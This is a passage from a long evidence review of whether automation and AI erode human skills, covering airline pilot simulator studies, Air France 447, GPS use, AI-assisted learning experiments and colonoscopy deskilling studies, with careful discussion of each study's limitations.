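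Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in working airline pilots. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator and took away parts of the automation. Only two said they ever practiced with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows pilots which way to steer. None practiced navigating by radio beacons without the computer's route for reference.

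The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. Flying on basic instruments during the arrival, they left their course in one of 48 chances and strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude in five. They missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots in seven of 48 chances, compared with four when the autopilot was flying. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when speed errors reached 38% in one of the two manual conditions.

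The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer. All but one could tune the beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

| Navigation error | Pilots who made it |
|---|---|
| Didn't set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Missed the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
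| Went below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. Several others read aloud an instruction on the chart to descend and then didn't descend.

The pilots also struggled with faulty instruments. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of such faults and gave each pilot a bad altimeter. All 16 remarked that something was wrong, but 12 strayed from their altitude, including all five who never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were working. Pilots who had practiced odd instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines practice the same few failures each time.

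Casner and colleagues think pilots can keep their thinking skills by closely following what the computer does. About every two minutes, they asked 16 pilots what was on their minds. Pilots who reported more wandering thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With so few pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. People who daydream more may also make more mistakes on any test, whether or not their skills have faded.

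The experiment also had no earlier scores for these pilots, and no comparison group that had kept navigating by beacon. Some of the pilots may always have been weak at it. The researchers told the second pilot not to point out mistakes, although a colleague would do so on a real flight, and chose an airport that most of the pilots had never used. The results show that experienced pilots could fly well by hand while navigating badly without the computer, but not how much better their navigation had once been.

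### Practice in the past few weeks

Other researchers measured hand-flying more finely and found bigger differences. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave airline pilots a difficult exercise in a Boeing 737 simulator. An examiner judged that a significant proportion of them flew it poorly. Pilots who had recently flown more by hand did better, but how much they had flown by hand over their careers was not related to their performance. Airspeed control was one of the skills that suffered. Pilots partly choose how much they fly by hand, though, so those who are good at it may do it more.

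Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann avoided much of that problem in *Flying the Needles* (2016). An airline picked 126 of its pilots at random, and each had to fly an approach to Munich in a simulator without the autopilot or flight director. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups:

| Group | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
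|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 24 | 3.5 |

The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. Comparing the four groups helps separate the effects of practice and age, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school six years earlier, but landed about seven times as often. Recent practice predicted performance much better than time since flight school or total flying hours did.

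*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper from the same project by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%) exceeded the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their license. With so few failures, that gap could be due to chance. But the captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large, and that difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

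These results don't really contradict those of Casner and colleagues, who counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale. The licensing limit is stricter, so a pilot whose flying has become less precise can exceed it well before losing control.

The long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which weighs more than four times as much as the A320 the short-haul pilots flew. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the heavier plane may even be steadier in gusts, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the difference in aircraft affected the results. A more basic problem is that the paper's subtitle names flight-deck automation as the cause, although both groups flew highly automated aircraft. Long-haul pilots land less often because their flights are longer. The study is good evidence that lack of practice harms fine control, but automation is only one reason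 pilots lack practice.

Pilots are also poor judges of their own decline. In a study described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate on all five. Surveys of whether people have lost skills to automation may therefore miss much of the loss.

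### Air France 447

Writers on automation often cite the loss of Air France Flight 447 as proof that pilots have forgotten how to fly. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot switched off. The captain was on a rest break, and one of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

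France's accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in 2012. They found that the co-pilot's control movements had destabilized the aircraft, and that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it or recognized the stall. Other crews had lost the same readings at cruising altitude and kept control.

The investigators listed as a contributing factor that neither co-pilot had any training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there. They didn't conclude that the co-pilots had lost a skill they once had, so this case is closer to never-skilling than to skill decay. Ordinary flights gave the co-pilots little chance to learn, because airliners normally have to use the autopilot to hold altitude in the airspace where they cruise.

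The BEA also found problems with the aircraft. The flight director may have prompted the co-pilot to keep pulling up. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and resumed when he lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set it off. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar cite the crash as an example of poor manual skill caused by too little recent practice and training. The investigation provides much stronger evidence for a lack of training than for a lack of recent practice.

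Casner and colleagues gave their 16 pilots a similar failure by blocking the simulator's airspeed system. Fifteen of them flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning at least once. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but half of the pilots set it off four or more times before they solved the problem. Confusion about airspeed was evidently not limited to the two co-pilots, although most pilots in the simulator reacted to the warning much better than those two did.

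Some less famous accidents are better examples of poor hand-flying. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to land by hand at East Midlands airport in England in fairly good weather. A missed setting left them slightly too high, which should have been easy to correct, but the pilot couldn't steady the aircraft and its tail struck the runway. The investigators named the pilot's inadequate manual skill as a significant factor, though they couldn't say that automation had eroded it.

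### Rustier pilots, safer flights

The British aviation regulator, the CAA, warned in *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004) that crews might no longer have the skills to react properly when automation failed. Flying has since become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an airline accident or attack fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airlines automated their cockpits over the same decades.

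Pilots can get worse at flying by hand while flying gets safer. Suppose pilots have to take over in a difficult situation on one flight in 1,000, and one in 1,000 of those takeovers ends in a crash, which makes one crash per million flights. Better automation then cuts difficult takeovers to one flight in 20,000, but pilots are now so out of practice that one takeover in 500 ends in a crash. Each takeover is twice as likely to end in a crash as before, but the overall rate has fallen by a factor of ten, to one crash per ten million flights.

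The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we can't use accident rates alone to determine whether skills have declined. A decline would still matter, because in this example pilots with their old skills would prevent half of the remaining crashes. The real improvement in safety came partly from automation and partly from better engines, weather forecasts, ground-collision warnings and crew training.

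Aviation may also be an unusually favorable case. Airlines test their pilots regularly, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and manufacturers change their designs in response. A company that automates its accounting or software development may have none of these protections.

### Drivers and accountants

Satellite navigation does for drivers roughly what the flight management computer does for pilots. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Drivers who had used GPS more over their lives did worse when they had to find their own way. They relied less on a mental map and noticed fewer landmarks.

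People with a poor sense of direction may use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot checked this and found that heavy users didn't think their sense of direction was worse than other people's. This is some evidence against that explanation, but people can misjudge their own abilities, as the pilots who overrated their flying did.

Dahmani and Bohbot also retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. This result fits skill decay, but 13 people are too few to establish how strong the relationship is. In a group that small, a correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Nobody assigned the drivers to use GPS, so something else, such as a move to an unfamiliar city or poorer health, could have affected both their habits and their memory.

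*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to manage its clients' fixed assets, including working out how much value buildings and machines lose each year. When the firm stopped using the software, it discovered that its accountants no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves, even though they had been responsible for the results.

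The researchers describe a vicious circle. As the software proved reliable, accountants paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped keeping up their own knowledge and checked the results less carefully. That made them less able to work without it, so they relied on it more. Managers didn't notice, because the accounts kept coming out on time and nobody had to use the missing skill until the software was gone.

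Of these cases, this one is the most like handing work to an agent, because the skill is entirely mental and the software did the whole job. But it covers a single firm, and the researchers reconstructed its history afterward instead of testing people along the way. Some of the accountants who knew the work best may have left, and newer ones may never have learned it, so the firm could have lost its expertise even if no individual forgot much.

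### How much of this is automation's fault?

Hundreds of studies have tested the same people before and after a break, and they provide good evidence that people lose skills they don't use. There is also good evidence that automation stops people from using some skills, since none of Casner's 16 pilots still practiced navigating without the computer. It is reasonable to conclude that automation causes skill decay. But the pilot studies compare different people at one point in time, and none tested the same pilots before and after their aircraft became more automated, so the size of the effect in experienced people is still a guess.

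How fast a skill fades seems to depend on the kind of skill. Pilots who have learned to handle the controls well can still do so adequately after years without practice, though they lose precision if they haven't practiced in the past few weeks. Keeping track of a situation, remembering procedures and diagnosing faults are more fragile skills. Mengelkoch's trainees had lost a significant part of them within four months, and some highly experienced airline pilots struggled with them too.

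Supervising a coding agent depends almost entirely on skills that are easily lost. A programmer can get some of the practice that Casner and colleagues think protects pilots by reading the agent's work closely, but gets much less by only checking whether the tests pass. Programmers also aren't tested regularly, as pilots are in simulators. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck's project had four simulator sessions a year and still flew less precisely than colleagues who landed more often. If Ruth had lost some of her ability to find faults in the payment code, no examiner would tell her, and she might not find out until an agent failed.

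## Do people learn less, or perform worse alone, after working with AI?

Researchers had to compare pilots whose careers also differed in other ways, because they couldn't randomly assign pilots to twenty years of automated flying. The effects of an hour of work with an AI assistant are much easier to test. Researchers can randomly choose who uses the assistant, then take it away and give everyone the same test. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in ability and motivation, so a clear difference in their scores is probably due to the AI.

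People may score low on such a test for three reasons. They may have learned less while working with AI, which is never-skilling on a small scale. They may know just as much but give up sooner. Or they may have lost a skill they already had. An hour of working with AI can affect learning and effort, but established skills fade over months, so short experiments provide little evidence about skill decay.

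### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Programmers often learn new libraries at work, and none of the participants had used Trio before. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

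Participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, one of which was to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other code ran. Half the participants had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution. Afterward, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average person in the AI group scored below about 77% of the people who had worked without AI. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

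The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that people need when they supervise an agent. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to debug. The group without AI learned more even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task.

The study had only 52 participants, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted a week. Participants were also paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible. A programmer who expected to maintain the code for a year might have asked the assistant more questions.

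### How the better learners used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
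| Left all the code to it | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the second task to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix errors scored lowest and were the slowest.

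These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Someone who asks why code works may be more curious or capable, and might have scored well anyway. The table is still useful for deciding what to test. The two top scorers had the assistant write their code, much like the four who left everything to it, but then asked it questions about the result. Before accepting agent A's fix, Ruth could also ask it why the system had counted refunds twice.

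### Owning a program without understanding it

Shen and Tamkin's assistant answered questions in a chat window, and people had to copy its code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (*(Im)Paired Programming*, 2026) studied an agent that edits the code directly. They had 54 computer science students build a variation of tic-tac-toe for the web. Some used the agent and could accept or reject its changes. The others had a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

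The students with the agent finished sooner and produced more accurate programs. They then answered twelve questions about their own code without looking at it, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. They scored much lower than the chatbot group, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. This gap between what people produce with AI and what they understand of it is called comprehension debt when it builds up.

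In the last part of the experiment, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their own program, such as a reset button and a new way to win, with only the restricted chatbot to help. The students who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from better programs. But when Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first programs were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. This result is less reliable than the comparison between the randomly assigned groups, because a student who writes an excellent program by hand is probably a stronger programmer than one who gets it from an agent. The researchers adjusted for scores on a short background quiz, but that removes only some of this difference.

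The results suggest that comprehension debt may not hurt at first if the agent's code is good. It would matter more if the code had an unexpected fault, which this experiment didn't include. Students who pasted the task into the prompt or accepted every edit automatically tended to understand the least, but they chose to work that way, so these habits may not have caused the difference.

### Giving up sooner

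People may also try less hard once the AI is gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so people could get the right answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

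The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and the others solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%.

This result had an attrition problem because the two groups lost different numbers and kinds of people. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. In all, exclusions removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group (3%) and 43 of the 163 in the other group (26%). If those 43 had stayed and solved 10% of the last three problems, the average without AI would have been 57%, the same as in the AI group, so the exclusions could explain the whole gap.

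Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them. They lost about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked solutions those people had already seen, and removed it when they removed the AI from the other group. The AI group still solved fewer of the final problems, but the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% compared with 77%). The AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the other group skipped 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

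The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Of its 201 participants, 168 remained after exclusions. The AI group solved 76% of the final questions, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped 8%, compared with 1%. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text that fast.

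The AI group gave up on more problems, but this would explain only about half of the gap in scores in each experiment, even if the group would have solved all the extra problems it skipped. The rest may come from lost practice, since people who copied answers had solved fewer fraction problems themselves.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The 12% who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, well above the group without AI. This suggests that people who were better at fractions chose to use less help, which would also explain some of the difference between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

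Participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on their answers, whereas a developer who skips a difficult bug has to explain it to somebody. The experiments took about 15 minutes, with the test at the end. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether daily use strengthens or weakens it.

### Charging for help

If easy answers reduce learning, people should learn more when they lose points for getting help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* with 124 people who solved logic puzzles. In each puzzle, they had to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and then alone again. Two groups had a help button that revealed the correct position of one object.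 Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points each time they asked for help.

| Condition | People | Average requests for help | Gain in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 42 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 39 | 3.3 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 43 | 6.7 | 1.32 |

The averages follow the expected order, but the evidence is weak. The differences in requests and in learning met only a lenient statistical threshold, which chance alone would meet about one time in ten. All three groups were equally accurate at the end. The clearest difference was in speed. People who had been given cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had been given none. Of the 82 people with a help button, 33 never pressed it, which would have diluted any effect.

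People who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, but how often they asked did not predict improvement. The relationship with thinking time was barely statistically significant, and the study did not assign anyone to think first. The finding fits the results from the programming and fractions studies. Someone who works on a puzzle for two minutes before asking for one position has practiced more than someone who asks right away.

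### Better practice, no better exam

In the best-known earlier experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some without AI. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI than those who had practiced without AI.

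The 17% drop was smaller than it sounds, at about 0.19 standard deviations, or roughly five points on a 100-point exam. Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well on the exam as those without AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against counting this as a benefit, because the hints prevented the harm but students learned no more than they would have without AI.

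A more recent experiment in a university course on mathematical proofs found neither harm nor benefit. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that 75 randomly chosen students got access to an AI system earlier than 78 others, and that their homework scores rose. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could be due to chance. These students may have made up for lost practice when they studied for the exam, which participants in an hour-long experiment can't do. Still, a teacher who relied on the homework scores would have misjudged what the students could do alone.

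Managers can make the same mistake with employees. In an experiment by BCG, consultants without a technical background used AI to do data science tasks they could not have done alone. Members of the research team reported in Fortune (2024) that people who had used AI did no better than their peers on a later knowledge test. The researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

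BizTechReports' *Generative AI Instantly Elevates the Aptitude of Knowledge Workers* reports that each consultant did only two of the three tasks, but the final test covered all three. Those who had done the coding task scored no better on a coding question than those who had not. However, the consultants didn't know a test was coming, so they had no reason to study what the AI produced. Their result shows a failure to learn, not a loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin described their experiment as a follow-up to find out whether technical professionals also miss out on learning in their own field.

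### Brain recordings, a survey and a study of confidence

Some widely quoted studies offer much weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connections between brain areas, and many of them couldn't quote from an essay they had just written. We would expect people's brains to do less when a machine does the writing, and this doesn't show lasting damage. Only 18 people came back for the session in which the ChatGPT users had to write without it. Milos Stankovic and colleagues have criticized the paper's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and its inconsistent reporting of results.

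Researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of AI at work. People who trusted the AI more said they did less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own abilities said they did more. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) lists self-report as the survey's main limitation. The researchers asked about effort on tasks done with AI, and people may sensibly think less about a routine email. The survey didn't test whether anyone had become worse at critical thinking.

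Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time. By the end, almost all used AI every day. On harder mathematics problems, participants were less sure they could prove their answers correct, and they got fewer right. But they could use ChatGPT on these problems and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show how well anyone would have done alone, or whether that changed.

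Records from a commercial learning platform are more relevant because they cover millions of interactions by people who were not in an experiment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses them to argue that students have spent less time on mathematics problems, and learned less from them, since ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot with problems that are not. This is reasonable, but other changes in those years could have affected the two kinds of problem differently.

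### When people learn more with AI

In many experiments, working with AI improved what people could later do alone. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 Middlebury College students spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI right afterward, those with access scored 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later, the ChatGPT group was still ahead by 3.9 percentage points, though that gap was less certain.

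Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, since students with access to AI broke the test's rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

They also combined 14 other experiments in which students took a test without AI. On average, earlier access to AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to put an average student ahead of about 58% of their classmates. The average covers very different tools and lessons, from ChatGPT for dental students to Google's Gemini in mathematics classes in Sierra Leone (a gain of 0.26). It excludes experiments on working adults, including Shen and Tamkin's. Three of the larger effects came from medical and dental courses with fewer than 200 students each, and small experiments are more likely to be published when they show an effect.

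Shen and Tamkin's result looks unusually bad, even compared with other programming studies. Across four trials with students learning to code, the effect of AI on the first test taken without it ranged from slightly negative (−0.07) to clearly positive (0.42), compared with −0.74 in Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers learning Trio. Chance may have exaggerated the Trio result, or programmers in a hurry may learn less than students do.

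Good AI tutoring can also be as effective as good teaching. Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more in the short run from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that school science students gave better written answers with an AI tutor than with ordinary revision, though the tutor's maker paid for the evaluation and some students dropped out.

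### What separates the good cases from the bad

The results seem to depend mainly on whether people still do the part of the work that would teach them something. In the fraction experiments, the practice consisted of finding the answer, and the AI gave people the answer. At Middlebury, students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things. Those with access spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, which was good preparation for a test on the subject.

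About 9% of the Middlebury students who used AI, only about six people, had it do the work for them. Their first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of students without AI, but a week later they had no advantage when they wrote alone. Contractor and Reyes found better evidence in six experiments. Researchers randomly varied how people used the same AI, for example by making it withhold answers or requiring students to take notes. In four of the six, people who had to do more of the thinking scored higher later, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In another, written advice stopped some students from pasting in questions but didn't raise their exam scores, so telling people to use AI well may not be enough.

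Time spent on the subject also matters. The Middlebury students had nothing else to do for 35 minutes, so any time they saved on writing went into the same subject. Outside a laboratory, people can spend that time on something else. Strömberg and colleagues found that Chinese secondary school students who used AI did worse on exams mainly if they finished their homework very quickly. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored the same.

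Background agents are worse than a chatbot on both counts, because the agent does the whole job while its user works on a different one. None of these experiments tested people who left an agent running while they did something else, but the results suggest that such people would learn little about the work unless they studied it afterward. At 9:56, Ruth accepts C's forty tests and goes back to her proposal. She may have learned something about the calendar import if she worked out what each test was for, but probably not if she only checked that they passed.

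Almost everyone in these experiments was learning something new or practicing something basic. Contractor and Reyes describe an exception, a 2026 experiment by David Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. After working with an AI drafting assistant, senior lawyers did better on their own than they would have without that experience, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps only the senior lawyers knew enough to recognize what was good in the AI's drafts and copy it.

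## Are experienced professionals losing skills they already had?

The experiments with learners show what people fail to learn when AI does the work. Researchers have a harder time finding out whether experienced people lose skills they already had, because they need a record of how well those people did before they got used to AI. The best-studied case is doctors who look for growths during colonoscopies, because clinics routinely record how often they find them. Programmers hand over much more of their work to AI, but most of what we know about their skills comes from asking them.

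### Nineteen doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more bowel cancer. AI software can now mark possible growths on the video during the examination.

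Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced this software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months or so after. The same 19 doctors, working in both periods, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4%). At their earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. Allowing for sampling error, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

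Each of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the software arrived, to allow time for the doctors to get used to it.

The doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI because their clinics were taking part in a trial that randomly assigned each day to AI or no AI. The software switched on or off automatically, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. But the deskilling study was observational, because patients weren't randomly assigned to come before or after the software arrived. Anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop.

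### What else changed that winter

Patients in the later period were younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men (45% instead of 38%), which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and for more than a third of patients, the clinics had not recorded the reason for the examination.

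The workload changed much more, rising from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its national bowel screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. These people may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which would show whether they hurried. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes a professor of clinical AI who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

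The results with the software on are puzzling too. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without the software a few months earlier. In 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, such software raised detection by about 8 points. Perhaps the doctors had begun to search less carefully whether the software was on or off. But perhaps the later patients just had fewer adenomas. In that case, the software raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, and the doctors had lost no skill. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

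Much of the fall also came from one clinic, where detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%. Based on the published counts, detection at the other three clinics combined fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance. A clinic with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some luck, and its rate will tend to drop afterward even if nothing changes. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened.

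### Did the other measures fall?

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) collect the published objections to the study. One is that two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the number of advanced adenomas, didn't fall significantly. They consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

I think this objection is weak for the first measure. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, and the detection rate fell by almost the same proportion. The fall in the average wasn't statistically significant because most patients have no adenomas and some have many, which makes the average noisy. When doctors did find adenomas in a patient, they found as many as before (1.9 on average), so the two measures are consistent.

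The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal. The doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. They found only about 90 advanced adenomas in the whole study, so it could easily have missed a moderate fall in the rate. Large growths are also easier to see, so if the doctors did get worse, they were probably missing mostly small adenomas, which are less dangerous.

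### Less skill, or less effort?

Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill. In Tatel's research on movement skills, people who stopped practicing altogether took more than six months to lose half their gains in accuracy. The Polish doctors had decades of experience and still did almost half their colonoscopies without AI, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten how to recognize an adenoma.

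The doctors could have started looking less hard within weeks. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast) got worse at detecting cancer when they expected help from a computer. A doctor who spends every other day waiting for the software to mark a growth may keep waiting on days when it is off, which would be automation complacency carried over to work without the automation.

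A missed adenoma has the same consequences for the patient whether the doctor lacked skill or attention. The remedy depends on the cause, though, because people can become attentive again much faster than they can relearn a skill.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more hopeful explanation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practice that part less and give more attention to the rest. Doctors with AI might spend less effort spotting growths and more on exposing every fold of the bowel or deciding what to do about what they find. Van de Sande and colleagues see nothing wrong with this as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. But they don't show that the Polish doctors got better at anything else, and exposing more of the bowel should have helped those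 doctors find more adenomas.

In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for proper trials. They didn't discuss the missing withdrawal times, which the original paper lists as a limitation.

If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, earlier trials may have exaggerated how much AI helps, because a typical trial compares doctors working with AI to the same doctors working without it. In Poland, AI appeared to add about 3 points to detection when researchers compared it with AI-free days in the same months, but detection with AI was still 3 points lower than before the software arrived.

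### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Most did about 100 or more in each phase. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

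Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. Three of the six did better at the end than at the start, and three did worse. With so few doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 percentage points.

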